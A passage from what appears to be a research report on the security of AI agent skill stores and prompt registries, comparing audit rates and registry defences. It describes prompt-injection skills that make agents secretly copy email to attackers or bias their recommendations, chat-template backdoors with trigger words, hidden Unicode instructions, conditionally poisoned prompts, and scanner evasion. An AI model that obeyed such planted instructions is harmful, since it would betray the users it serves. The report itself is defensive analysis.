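| Koi | ClawHub | February 16 | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% | Continued scanning |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | February 3 | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | Not given | 49 of 2,556 | 1.9% | Judged "likely malicious" |
| Liu and colleagues | skillsmp.com | January | 136 of 73,193 | 0.19% | Suspicious behavior when run, then manual review |
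| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest | January | 21 of 25,187 | 0.08% | Suspicious behavior when run, then manual review |
| ESET | Several | March to May | Over 3,000 of 900,000 | 0.33% | ESET's classification |

### Why the rates differ so much

The ClawHavoc campaign accounts for most of the difference between Koi's rate and the lowest ones. Without its 335 skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the brand impersonator's 85 skills, Liu and colleagues' rate would drop to 0.07%. ClawHub was also very small when the ClawHavoc skills were uploaded. They would have made up only 0.5% of the registry in July, when it had 68,096 entries. In a small store, prevalence depends heavily on whether someone has just uploaded malware in bulk.

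Dates also matter because, according to Unit 42, ClawHub began screening skills after the February reports and blocking downloads of those it found malicious. A later crawl of the public catalog therefore shows only what remains after removals. Snyk's count, by contrast, included skills that ClawHub no longer hosted.

How researchers confirm attacks also affects which ones they find. Liu and colleagues confirmed a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved during an automated run. A ClawHavoc skill that asks a person to paste a command into a terminal might do nothing in such a test. Koi's researcher could recognize that request as a fake prerequisite by reading it, and once he knew the template, he could easily identify the other copies.

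Comparing stores requires some caution, even when the method is the same. Pandey and colleagues warn that a few prolific accounts can shift the rates on skillsmp.com, making them closer to rates per publisher than per skill. Publishers in the sample averaged 4.1 listings each on skillsmp.com, compared with 1.7 on ClawHub.

These rates do not measure a user's chance of installing something harmful. Snyk (2026) told readers that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical security flaw, which would be true if people chose skills at random. But Snyk found no critical issues when it scanned the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Popular skills may well be safer than the average listing, though the comparison is loose because skills.sh is a different store.

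### Malicious skills and risky skills

Snyk's 13% is a rate of critical issues, which is easily mistaken for a rate of malicious skills. Snyk's researchers had confirmed 76 malicious payloads, but the headline of its announcement reported "1467 Malicious Payloads", which was the number of skills with a security issue of any severity. The headline also put prompt injection (hidden or deceptive instructions to the model) at 36%, but in the results, the detector for it flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills.

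Detectors reported prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download in each of the 534 skills with a critical issue (13.4%). These findings can indicate an attack but do not prove one. The less severe categories are weak evidence of an author's intentions. They include skills that fetch content from outside sources (17.7% of ClawHub) and skills with direct access to money (8.7%), features that an agent needs to read the news or trade cryptocurrency. Such a skill might still expose the user to an attack, because a stranger could plant instructions in a page that the agent reads.

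The result can depend as much on the scanner as on the store. *Context Matters* (2026) compares five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.1%). Xiong and Zhang found a similar spread on ClawHub, where at least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 of 61,990 listings and all three flagged 446.

Most flags on ClawHub meant "suspicious". VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, labeled 210 listings malicious, and the scanner built on a language model labeled one. The reported rate could therefore be 39% or close to zero, depending on whether it includes every flag or only the "malicious" labels.

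### Harm through instructions and harm through programs

Liu and colleagues found 632 separate security problems in their 157 malicious skills. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in script files. These percentages only describe where the problems were, so they don't establish that most of the attacks worked by manipulating the model. For example, a line in SKILL.md that downloads and runs a program counts as a problem in the instructions, although the program does the damage.

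In 110 of the 157 malicious skills (70%), the attacker relied on downloading and running outside code and didn't try to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 (10%) tried to override the instructions but didn't use outside code, and eight did both. The other 23 did neither.

All 76 skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious triggered its malicious-code detector, and 91% also triggered its prompt-injection detector. But in a sample scan that Snyk published, a single disguised download command triggered both. The 91% may therefore include many skills that deliver malware without prompt injection.

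Other collections also consist mostly of conventional malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyzes 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, of which 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. The paper warns that this reflects a few large campaigns more than the full range of possible attacks. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of 67,453 skills, most "malicious" verdicts were based on evidence of malware in the bundled code. However, only 44.3% of ClawHub's skills contained any code in March, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026).

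The instruction attacks, though the smaller group, are more relevant to ordinary prompts. One email skill in Liu and colleagues' collection instructed the agent to blind-copy messages to the attacker and not tell the user. A Slack skill banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. A third skill redirected every request meant for Claude through the attacker's server, much as AgentSmith could have done on LangSmith's hub.

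Unit 42 found two more examples that were still available on ClawHub after the registry had begun scanning. A skill called `money-radar` posed as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and always use their referral links. The publisher could update the recommendations at any time without changing the installed skill. The other, `letssendit`, got agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. Neither scheme depended on stealing passwords or infecting the user's computer.

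It isn't always clear whether an instruction attack belongs in a count of malicious skills. Snyk's 76 include `moltbookagent`, although the researchers note that it took "no malicious action per se". Its instructions were meant to make the agent abandon its safety rules, and they added hidden characters to everything the agent wrote. *MalSkillBench* also describes a helper script that rewrote the agent's prompt. An auditor who counted only theft and malware could reasonably have excluded this skill.

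### Hosted assistants and plain text

In the largest earlier study of a prompt store, Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 custom GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store and found policy violations in 2,051 of them (0.27%), as Liu and colleagues report. This rate measures something different from the rates for skills, though it is close to the lower ones. The violations included privacy leaks and the generation of harmful content, and a custom GPT that writes harmful content at its user's request breaks OpenAI's rules without attacking that user.

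There seems to be no comparable audit of stores that sell or share plain text, such as PromptBase, FlowGPT and AIPRM. The methods that worked on skill registries would be of limited use there, because a text prompt has no script to run in an isolated environment and a chatbot without tools cannot send stolen passwords anywhere. If a prompt made a chatbot quietly favor one broker in its financial advice, an auditor monitoring network traffic would see nothing unusual. Researchers have built prompts in the laboratory that mislead a model only on chosen questions, but nobody appears to have searched these stores for them, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the stores are clean.

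## Why can a prompt's stored text fail to show what it will do?

A store reviews a prompt's text, but the user gets a model's reply, which also depends on several things the store usually doesn't have.

### What the reply depends on

A simple function shows the relationship:

reply = *M*( *T*(*p*, *c*, *u*), *s* )

Here *p* is the stored prompt, *u* is the user's message, and *c* is any other material in context, such as earlier messages, files and web pages. The chat template *T* combines them into a single text. The model *M* generates the reply from that text, and the sampling settings *s* control how random its word choices are. A prompt store holds *p*. Some prompt manifests also include model settings, but they leave out the template and the conversation.

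Chance can change the reply even if everything else stays the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, a study of malicious chat templates, set out the usual formula. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a reply *y* to an assembled text *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

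Chat applications usually pick each next token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, should produce the same reply each time. With random sampling, a reviewer who tries a prompt once sees only one of many possible replies. If a prompt led the model to recommend a fraudulent website in 2% of its replies, a reviewer who ran it 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

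A stored prompt's effect can also depend on earlier messages in the conversation. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes a system prompt that rates sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). An attacker has added two examples to it, one about a sunny day and one about Friday, both wrongly given low scores. At first these would mainly affect sentences about weather or dates. But the attacker could then have the model rate a sentence about getting chocolate on a Friday and another about a picnic on a sunny day. After that, a sentence about chocolate at a picnic might also get a low rating, although the stored prompt mentions neither chocolate nor picnics.

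An agent's other skills are also part of its context. SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026), a machine-written summary of a research paper, describes skills that looked harmless individually but did harm when an agent used them together. A store that reviews each skill separately would have no reason to reject any of them.

Guo and Cai also formally define a poisoned prompt. An altered prompt counts as poisoned if, for some set of user messages, a given model's output always differs from its output under the original prompt. A store would have trouble applying this test because it seldom has a clean original of a stranger's prompt. Correcting a mistake in a prompt also changes the output, so somebody still has to judge whether the change harms the user.

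### A web page that changes after review

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill called `brand-landingpage`. The skill interviewed users about their brand, then built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR said it had needed less than an hour to prepare. The Hacker News (2026) describes what happened next:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill could share in the repository's reputation. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
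2. The skill contained no setup commands of its own. It had the agent follow the Stitch documentation at a link, which pointed to a domain that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those that skills.sh uses, judged the skill safe.
3. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page instructed agents to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

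AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace, which gave it a commercial reason to make the danger look large. The method would work the same way with far fewer users.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file, which was still on GitHub in September. Its instructions to the agent were to consult the latest documentation, treat it as authoritative, install whatever was missing, spare the user the technical details and never display the user's access key. Hoppe points out that a careful author would write much the same for any new tool, and that only the documentation's address was wrong.

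Hoppe thinks anyone who didn't already know Stitch's real address had no chance of noticing. That seems too pessimistic, since a suspicious reviewer could have looked the address up. But checking who owns a linked domain only helps as long as the domain keeps a trustworthy owner. In September 2026, Manifold Security found that some placeholder domains, web addresses that authors use as examples, were redirecting visitors to scams. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that 359,000 files on GitHub cited them too. The people who wrote those skills probably meant no harm. The redirects were cloaked, so only some visitors saw them. Manifold observed them on Macs, and an automated scanner that followed the same links from a server might have found nothing.

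A store can read every linked page during its review, but the pages can change afterward. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns that skills which fetch outside content are risky for this reason. Banning such skills would exclude many, since about 18% of the ClawHub skills in Snyk's February audit drew on outside sources.

### Instructions that the chat template adds

A chat template normally just marks where the system prompt and each message begin and end. Wang and colleagues altered some templates to insert an extra sentence after the system prompt. Users would see only the prompt they had written or downloaded, while the model would receive the longer version. The attack does not require changing the model.

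The extra sentence told the model, which was sorting texts into categories, to put any text containing a certain trigger into a category the attacker chose. One version used the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger, and the other used the sentence "I watched this movie". The researchers tried both on five collections of texts, including film reviews, text messages and news stories.

They tested six open models and three that they classed as closed-source. Outsiders can't change a closed model's template, so for those three they put the rule directly into the system prompt. They used greedy decoding throughout to keep chance out of the results. These are the success rates for the one-word trigger on two of the collections:

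| Model | Film reviews, two categories | Amazon reviews, six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 16.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.87% | 46.33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.62% | 35.58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 95.25% | 78.83% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 99.62% | 47.25% |
| Mistral-Small | 100% | 16.58% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.00% | 30.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 92.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 97.66% |

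The chance rates are well above zero because some texts belonged in the attacker's category anyway. The rule therefore had no visible effect on Mistral-Small with the Amazon reviews, where the rate was 16.58%, although it worked every time with the film reviews. Across both triggers and all five collections, the closed models followed the rule 91–100% of the time, and the open models from below 6% to 100%.

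Wang and colleagues suspect that models better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones. If so, the attack should get easier as models improve. The nine models tested are all at least a year old now, so the study can't confirm this for current models.

Accuracy on texts without the trigger rarely fell by more than a few points, so an ordinary quality test would usually have missed the attack. The main exception was Mistral-Small under the attack with a one-word trigger. Its accuracy at recognizing spam in texts without the trigger fell from 77.25% to 51.75%, hardly better than guessing.

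Hugging Face's checks caught none of the altered templates. The researchers also asked GPT-4o five times per template whether it contained harmful instructions. In 35 of 40 test cases, GPT-4o missed the added rule all five times, though it never flagged a clean template. The rule was in plain English, so a person who opened the template file would have had a fair chance of noticing it. But someone reviewing a system prompt in a prompt store has no reason to open that file, because it comes with the model, usually from another publisher on another site.

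### Text that a reviewer can't see

A stored file sometimes contains harmful instructions that a reviewer misses because the screen doesn't show them. Attackers already hide instructions this way, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), a post that followed the company's analysis of 35,878 agent skills.

*Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates one way to hide instructions in a prompt. It adds them to a genuine OpenAI skill as Unicode tag characters, which most programs don't display but some models can read. A person who opened the altered skill would see only OpenAI's wording.

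Formatting can have a similar effect. Many websites display a SKILL.md file as a formatted page that leaves out any comments, but an agent reads the raw file, including the comments.

This gap between a prompt's text and its effect is the easiest to close, because the characters are in the file and a short program can find them. The blog's author built a basic scanner and had an agent propose changes to OpenClaw that would catch such attacks. A store couldn't ban all tag characters, because a few flag emoji use them, but a whole paragraph of them would be suspicious.

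### Failures on chosen questions only

Conditional poisoning is harder to find because a reviewer can read every word of the prompt and still not see what is wrong with it. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2026) introduces a program that writes such prompts. The paper assumes that an attacker uploads a prompt to a public site under an appealing description, such as a history tutor, and that the site may run standard filters on the text. A user who downloads the prompt gets good answers to most questions and so has no reason to doubt the answer to the one question the attacker is targeting. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the model, and the attack costs about $2 per target question.

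The program looks for a prompt that produces wrong answers to the target question and right answers to everything else. The prompt must also read fluently and not resemble the target question, so that neither a filter nor a reader can guess the topic. A language model first rewrites the whole prompt many times. The program then makes small changes to single words, including misspellings.

For their main test, Pham and Le sampled 100 trivia questions that each open model had answered correctly with a hand-written prompt. The program used only ten paraphrases of a target question and 20 ordinary questions. They then tested its prompts on 100 new paraphrases and 1,000 new ordinary questions. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's. A score of 100 is a perfect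 match.

| Model | Ordinary questions: hand-written prompt | Ordinary questions: poisoned prompt | Targeted questions: hand-written prompt | Targeted questions: poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.09 | 63.84 | 54.00 | 33.36 |
| Llama2-13B | 85.00 | 66.77 | 96.50 | 32.66 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.11 | 43.99 | 100.00 | 28.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.74 | 50.31 | 95.47 | 34.94 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.15 | 61.00 | 99.55 | 69.47 |
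| GPT-4o-mini | 68.22 | 71.44 | 99.28 | 52.44 |

On Llama2-7B, the poisoned prompt scored 63.84 on ordinary questions and 33.36 on targeted ones, a difference of about 30 points. That gap overstates the attack's effect, because the hand-written prompt already scored 19 points lower on the targeted questions. Poisoning lowered the targeted score by about 21 points and the ordinary score by about 9. The attack worked better on DeepSeek-7B, where the targeted score fell by 72 points and the ordinary score by only 8.

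Five of the six models lost between 6 and 18 points of accuracy on ordinary questions. Pham and Le could not recover it by giving the program more of these questions. They suspect that changing a model's answer on one subject inevitably affects its answers on related ones.

A store could test for this loss, but it would need to know how well the prompt should perform. Llama2-7B with no system prompt scored 66.48 on ordinary questions, less than 3 points above its score with the poisoned prompt. A store that compared the two scores might conclude only that the prompt wasn't very good. GPT-4o-mini showed no loss, although that result comes from only ten target questions.

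To catch the targeted failure, the store would have to ask about the right subject. If one in 10,000 questions that users might ask triggered the failure, a test with 1,000 random questions would miss it about 90% of the time. Even if one of the test questions did trigger it, a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

In a second experiment, Pham and Le tried to make models give particular false answers on subjects such as health and politics. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score for matching the attacker's answer rose from 41.52 to 73.03 when the model chose between two options, but only from 58.55 to 62.18 when it answered in its own words. At least on that model, an attacker would find it easier to cause errors in general than to plant a specific lie in an open-ended answer.

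The search failed on Qwen2.5-7B without the misspellings. But when another model cleaned up the finished poisoned prompts for DeepSeek-7B, the score for the attacker's answers in the two-option test fell only from 58.9 to 55.8. The attack therefore doesn't seem to depend on the misspellings once the program has found a prompt that works. Rejecting every prompt with a typo wouldn't solve the problem either, because real system prompts contain plenty of typos.

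Pham and Le ran no study with human reviewers, so it isn't known whether people would notice anything strange about these prompts. They also tested only single questions, not longer conversations. They used older models, such as Llama 2 from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so the attack might work better or worse on the models people use now. Larger size alone did not protect the models. Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones kept more of their ordinary accuracy under attack, which would make the poisoning harder to notice.

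### Reasonable advice that tilts a choice

*A Finger on the Scale* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for a subtler attack, in which every sentence of a skill is advice that a reviewer might accept. Its method, SkillShift, adds such advice to a shopping skill to make the agent favor the sportswear brand Li-Ning.

The method was not allowed to change the list of products or their order, or to tell the agent outright to choose Li-Ning. It could mention the brand only in examples. It could suggest which qualities matter most in a product, how to choose between similar products and what a good recommendation looks like.

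An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 50 shopping requests three times each. It chose Li-Ning 37% of the time with the original skill and 81% of the time with the altered one. In a second task, the agent had to pick one of five Python packages for working with tables of data, and the share of picks for the favored package, `polars`, rose from 0% to 63%. The agent always picked something from the list and answered in the right format.

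Neutral text of the same length had almost no effect, so the skill's extra length did not cause the change. The researchers developed the advice on 30 of the 50 requests, and it worked about as well on the other 20 shopping requests and better on the other 20 package requests. The same text also worked on five other models, though the size of the effect varied a good deal. On GPT-5.4, one of the five, Li-Ning's share rose from 31% to 56%.

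For comparison, Li and colleagues tried a skill that contained an open order to pick the target. It worked 98–100% of the time, but four of six detectors flagged it. None of the six could distinguish the SkillShift versions from the originals, and three registries, including ClawHub, accepted the altered versions without warning of an attack. Another tool warned of bias but gave no score comparable with the others'.

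The damage to any one user may be slight. Someone who wants running shoes still gets them, and `polars` is a respectable package. A language model rated 50 pieces of the resulting code in each condition, and the mean score was 0.506 with the altered skill and 0.558 with the original. Nobody ran the code or checked whether the difference could be due to chance. The stronger objection is that users think the agent is working for them when its advice also serves a company they don't know about.

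A reviewer would struggle to prove this from the file. An honest expert could write the same criteria out of conviction, and the bias shows only when somebody runs the skill many times and counts the choices. Li and colleagues could compare the results with those of the original skill, but a store often won't have the original. They suggest that auditors also swap product names or attributes, or reorder the list, and check whether the agent's choices change as they should. Their evidence covers only two tasks, so it is a weak guide to how easily the method would work for other tasks, such as medical or financial advice.

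Worked examples in a prompt can also mislead a reviewer by reaching correct answers through a faulty method. Guo and Cai describe a prompt that teaches a model to compare decimal numbers. In one example, 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. In another, 10.22 is greater than 10.11 because 22 is greater than 11. Both answers are correct, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would find no mistake. But a model that applies the same method to 7.8 and 7.18 will pick 7.18 as the greater number, because 18 is greater than 8.

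### Prompts that outsiders never see

OpenAI can inspect the instructions behind a custom GPT, but a researcher outside the company can only ask it questions and study the replies. Finding a conditionally poisoned prompt would take such questioning even if the researcher could read its text, but the text might hint at which questions to ask. The publisher of a skill can get some of the same secrecy by keeping the important content on a server, as the publisher of `money-radar` did with its list of financial products.

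Paid listings raise a smaller problem. Researchers, like other buyers, can read a PromptBase prompt after paying for it. At $2.99 each, roughly the lowest usual price, all 330,000 prompts would cost nearly $1 million. PromptBase has every text and could check them all, but outsiders would have no cheap way to find out how well it had checked them.

### How different is this from a package?

Package reviewers face most of these problems too. The malicious `axios` releases downloaded their backdoor when installed. The payload in `flatmap-stream` was encrypted and did nothing unless a developer was building the Copay wallet, so it closely resembles conditional poisoning. Invisible characters can hide content in source code as well as in prompts.

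In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that, for any nontrivial property of what programs compute, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. So no scanner can sort all possible packages into harmless and malicious ones without mistakes.

Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, though, and a reviewer checks only one at a time. The JavaScript standard defines what each line of a package does. If a small package has no way to open a network connection or run code from elsewhere, a careful reviewer can establish that and rely on it for every user. An encrypted block that the reviewer can't explain is reason enough to reject a package.

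A prompt reviewer has no such standard and can't reach this kind of certainty. The condition in `flatmap-stream` was hard to find, but it was in the package's files. No particular line of a PARASITE prompt contains the condition, which arises from how a certain model responds to the wording as a whole. Someone with the model, the template, the settings, the full conversation and a record of the random choices could in principle reproduce a reply exactly, but the store has only the prompt.

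Packages and prompts also differ in how they treat outside text. If a package downloads a page of documentation, the page remains data unless some code runs it, and a reviewer can search for that code. An agent, by contrast, reads documentation in order to act on it. Guo and Cai note that a prompt is both input and instruction, which blurs the boundary between data and commands. AIR's skill needed no special line to make an agent treat a web page as instructions, because agents normally follow instructions they read.

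The other differences are matters of degree. A store could require skill authors to include their documentation instead of linking to it, just as a registry could refuse packages that download code. Skills are usually short and in plain language, while much package code is compressed into a form that people can barely read, so an open instruction to send passwords to a stranger is easier to spot in a skill than in a package. Reading is much less useful against AIR's skill or the SkillShift skills, which contained no such instruction.

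## Do publisher checks and name rules carry over?

When a prompt's text reveals so little, it helps to know who published it. Checks on accounts and names depend less on what a store delivers than other registry controls do, since a thief can misuse a stolen password on a prompt store or a package registry. They are weaker against an attacker who publishes from his own account under a name he is entitled to use.

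### Logging in and releasing a package

npm began to require two-factor authentication in 2022, starting with the maintainers of its most popular packages, and PyPI has required it of all publishers since January 2024. An attacker who has only a stolen password can no longer publish. But Qix had a second factor and lost his account anyway.

Automated releases are harder to protect because nobody is there to enter a two-factor code. Many maintainers stored access tokens on their build servers, and some of these tokens allowed publishing without a second factor. After the Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub announced that npm would soon allow only three ways to publish: from a maintainer's computer with two-factor authentication, with a token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing, which gives an identified build service a short-lived credential.

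According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new npm tokens that can publish expire after seven days by default, down from 30. Maintainers can choose a lifetime of up to 90 days, whereas previously there was no upper limit.

Even seven days gives a worm enough time, since the @antv attacker needed only about an hour. On the day of that attack, May 19, 2026, npm cancelled every token that could publish without a second factor, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. The reset made stolen tokens useless, but some automated releases failed until maintainers stored new tokens, so the practice of storing tokens continued.

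That same month npm made staged publishing generally available, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes. It adds a person to an automated release:

1. The build service uploads the finished package to a queue. This step needs no second factor and works with any type of token, according to npm.
2. A maintainer reviews the package on npm's website or from the command line.
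3. The maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, and only then can anyone install it.

According to npm's *Staged publishing*, npm publishes a placeholder numbered 0.0.0-stage while a new package is staged, so the package's name becomes public before its contents do.

Staging would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious releases would have waited in the queue until a maintainer questioned them. It would have helped less with `axios`, because that attacker controlled the maintainer's computer and might have been able to approve a release from it. A maintainer who expects a release may also approve it without checking its contents.

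The larger weakness is that staging is optional. AsyncAPI's release process was still publishing directly to npm when it was attacked in July.

npm added another safeguard in June. If the owner of a high-impact account changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours, GitHub reports. The real owner then has three days to notice a hijacking before the thief can publish anything.

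It's hard to say how many attacks these measures have prevented, because a failed login leaves no malicious package to count. The worms of 2026 do show that attackers found ways around the rules.

### The same checks on a prompt store

These account rules don't depend on code, so a prompt store could adopt them unchanged. ClawHub and skills.sh already benefit from them indirectly because they rely on GitHub accounts, and GitHub committed to requiring two-factor authentication from everyone who contributes code on its site by the end of 2023.

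In May 2026, OpenClaw said ClawHub required those accounts to be at least one week old, a limit meant to slow abuse without blocking legitimate contributors. A user's publishing guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that gives the minimum as 14 days, so the limit may have varied. An attacker can meet either limit by registering accounts in advance and waiting.

Publishing from a build server, however, involves a separate ClawHub token. OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains how to set up trusted publishing for plugins (extensions that run code), but the automated workflow for skills still uses a stored token. Anyone who steals that token can submit a new version of the skill.

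ClawHub holds each submission until it passes automated security checks. npm's queue also holds releases, but on ClawHub software makes the decision, and nobody asks the skill's author whether the release is genuine. The checks might catch an obvious password stealer but probably not a few sentences of slanted advice, since ClawHub accepted the SkillShift skills without warning of an attack.

Approval by the author could work better for prompts than for packages. The author, unlike the store, usually has a clean original. If somebody uses a stolen token to replace a history tutor's instructions with a conditionally poisoned version, the author only has to see that the wording has changed and that nobody on the team changed it, without working out what the new wording does. Most skills are also short enough to compare with the original in a few minutes.

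A team that uses LangSmith's hub can add a similar approval step with tags, by moving the `production` tag to a new version of a prompt only after a colleague has read it. This offers no protection if one stolen key can both save the new version and move the tag. skills.sh has no release to approve, because people install whatever is in the author's repository at the time.

Account checks can also deal with attackers who publish in bulk. OpenSourceMalware found that 386 malicious skills uploaded to ClawHub between January 31 and February 2 all connected to the same server. A single actor was behind most of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed on two other stores. ClawHub now looks for signs of abuse by publishers every day and, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, can automatically warn a publisher, then act against the account if the signs persist.

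### Who may use a name

Registries have two main defenses against lookalike names. The first is to treat similar spellings as identical. PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as interchangeable. It also refuses new names that differ from existing ones only in easily confused characters, such as the letter l and the number 1. npm has ignored punctuation when comparing names since late 2017, so nobody could now register `crossenv` next to `cross-env`.

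Such rules don't catch a name that adds a word to an existing one. The package that delivered the `axios` backdoor, `plain-crypto-js`, put "plain" in front of a real library's name. A registry that banned every name containing another package's name would also block thousands of legitimate add-ons.

The second defense is the scope, a prefix tied to one owner, as in `@owner/package`. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* explains that on npm only authorized members of an organization can publish under its scope. A company that owns its scope and uses it for internal packages is therefore safe from Birsan's trick of publishing the same names publicly. But according to SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting*, npm gives scopes to whoever asks first and doesn't check trademarks, so a shared scope shows that two packages have the same owner but not who that owner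 is.

Scopes suit prompts just as well, provided that the store enforces them. ClawHub didn't always enforce them. In June 2026 the security firm Manifold found that 23 of the store's 557 scoped plugins used the scopes `@openclaw` or `@clawhub` but belonged to unrelated accounts. Their names made them look like official products. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* notes that such a name is a risk even if the code is harmless, presumably because the plugin's owner can add something malicious later.

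Manifold reported the plugins on June 17, and ClawHub had unlisted them by June 19, according to VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. ClawHub now rejects plugins whose scope doesn't match the publisher. It also stops publishers from labeling skills with topics such as "official", "verified" or "staff-pick".

ClawHub's staff settle disputes over names after somebody complains, so the process depends on the rightful owner finding the imitation. They accept evidence such as control of a web domain, a project's history on GitHub or ownership of the same scope on npm, and they can transfer, rename or hide an entry. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* warns that staff will not transfer every matching name.

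Other stores tie names to accounts in different ways:

| Store | What a publisher needs | What the name identifies |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | A GitHub account of a minimum age | A ClawHub owner |
| skills.sh | A GitHub repository | A GitHub account |
| LangSmith's hub | An account with a public handle | The handle |
| GPT Store (at its opening in January 2024) | A verified name or website | The builder's name or website |
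| Official MCP registry | A GitHub login or proof of control over a domain | The GitHub account or domain |

The last of these lists servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A publisher who proves control of `example.com` can use names that begin with `com.example`. This is the strictest rule in the table, but anyone can buy a domain that resembles someone else's.

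Prompt stores could ask publishers for more. To sell apps on GitHub's marketplace, an organization must give GitHub contact details, turn on two-factor authentication and verify a domain, according to GitHub's *Applying for publisher verification for your organization*.

### When nobody asks for the exact name

A name rule protects people who ask for something by name. Package users mostly do this, since a project's configuration lists its dependencies by name and the installer fetches exactly those. Someone who wants a prompt for writing cover letters may instead search for "cover letter" and take whichever result sounds best.

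Copying an entry under a new title is also easy, since a prompt may be a few paragraphs long and rules about names don't detect copied text. According to OpenClaw, skills on ClawHub carry a license that lets anybody modify and redistribute them. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids impersonating the original publisher and flooding the store with near-identical skills, but a single altered copy under a different brand might break neither rule.

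With skills, the agent often chooses which one to use. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) made copies of 100 popular ClawHub skills that differed from the originals only by one sentence added to the description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was actively maintained or trustworthy. An agent then chose between the original and the copy for an ordinary request. All four models tested chose the copy more often than the original. Over 2,000 trials per model, they chose it 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

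Before an agent can choose a skill, the skill has to appear in the search results. Saha and colleagues built their own version of ClawHub's ranking, which scores each skill as follows:

score = matching words + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The logarithm reduces the effect of popularity. If it is a natural logarithm, a skill with ten times as many downloads as another gains only about 0.18 points over it. The researchers used a program to choose about 20 tokens of text that would bring each skill closer in meaning to a search such as "travel", then appended the text to the skill. When they gave the altered skills 579 downloads, the average for ClawHub, the skills outranked the baseline in 74% of cases.

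They also tried the attack with newly published skills that had no downloads. The altered versions won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the originals had collected some downloads by then. The added text could also reveal the attack. In one example it began "Translate Travel Navigator Language Skills Quiz", which a person would recognize as nonsense.

Saha and colleagues tested search and selection separately, but an attack has to succeed at both. *MetaCascade* (2026) counts an attack as successful only when the same malicious skill reaches the agent's list of candidates and the agent then selects it.

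A user can avoid this problem by naming the exact skill and its owner, as a package user would, but somebody has to find the right owner first.

### The Paperclip clones

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported an attack that obeyed every naming rule the store had. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip, which imitated a popular AI tool named Paperclip:

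1. On July 2 the attacker created a GitHub organization called `getpaperclipai` and filled it with a complete copy of the genuine project, which belongs to `paperclipai`.
2. By July 5 the copied skills were on skills.sh. They were still identical to the originals, and one of them already showed 2,264 installs.
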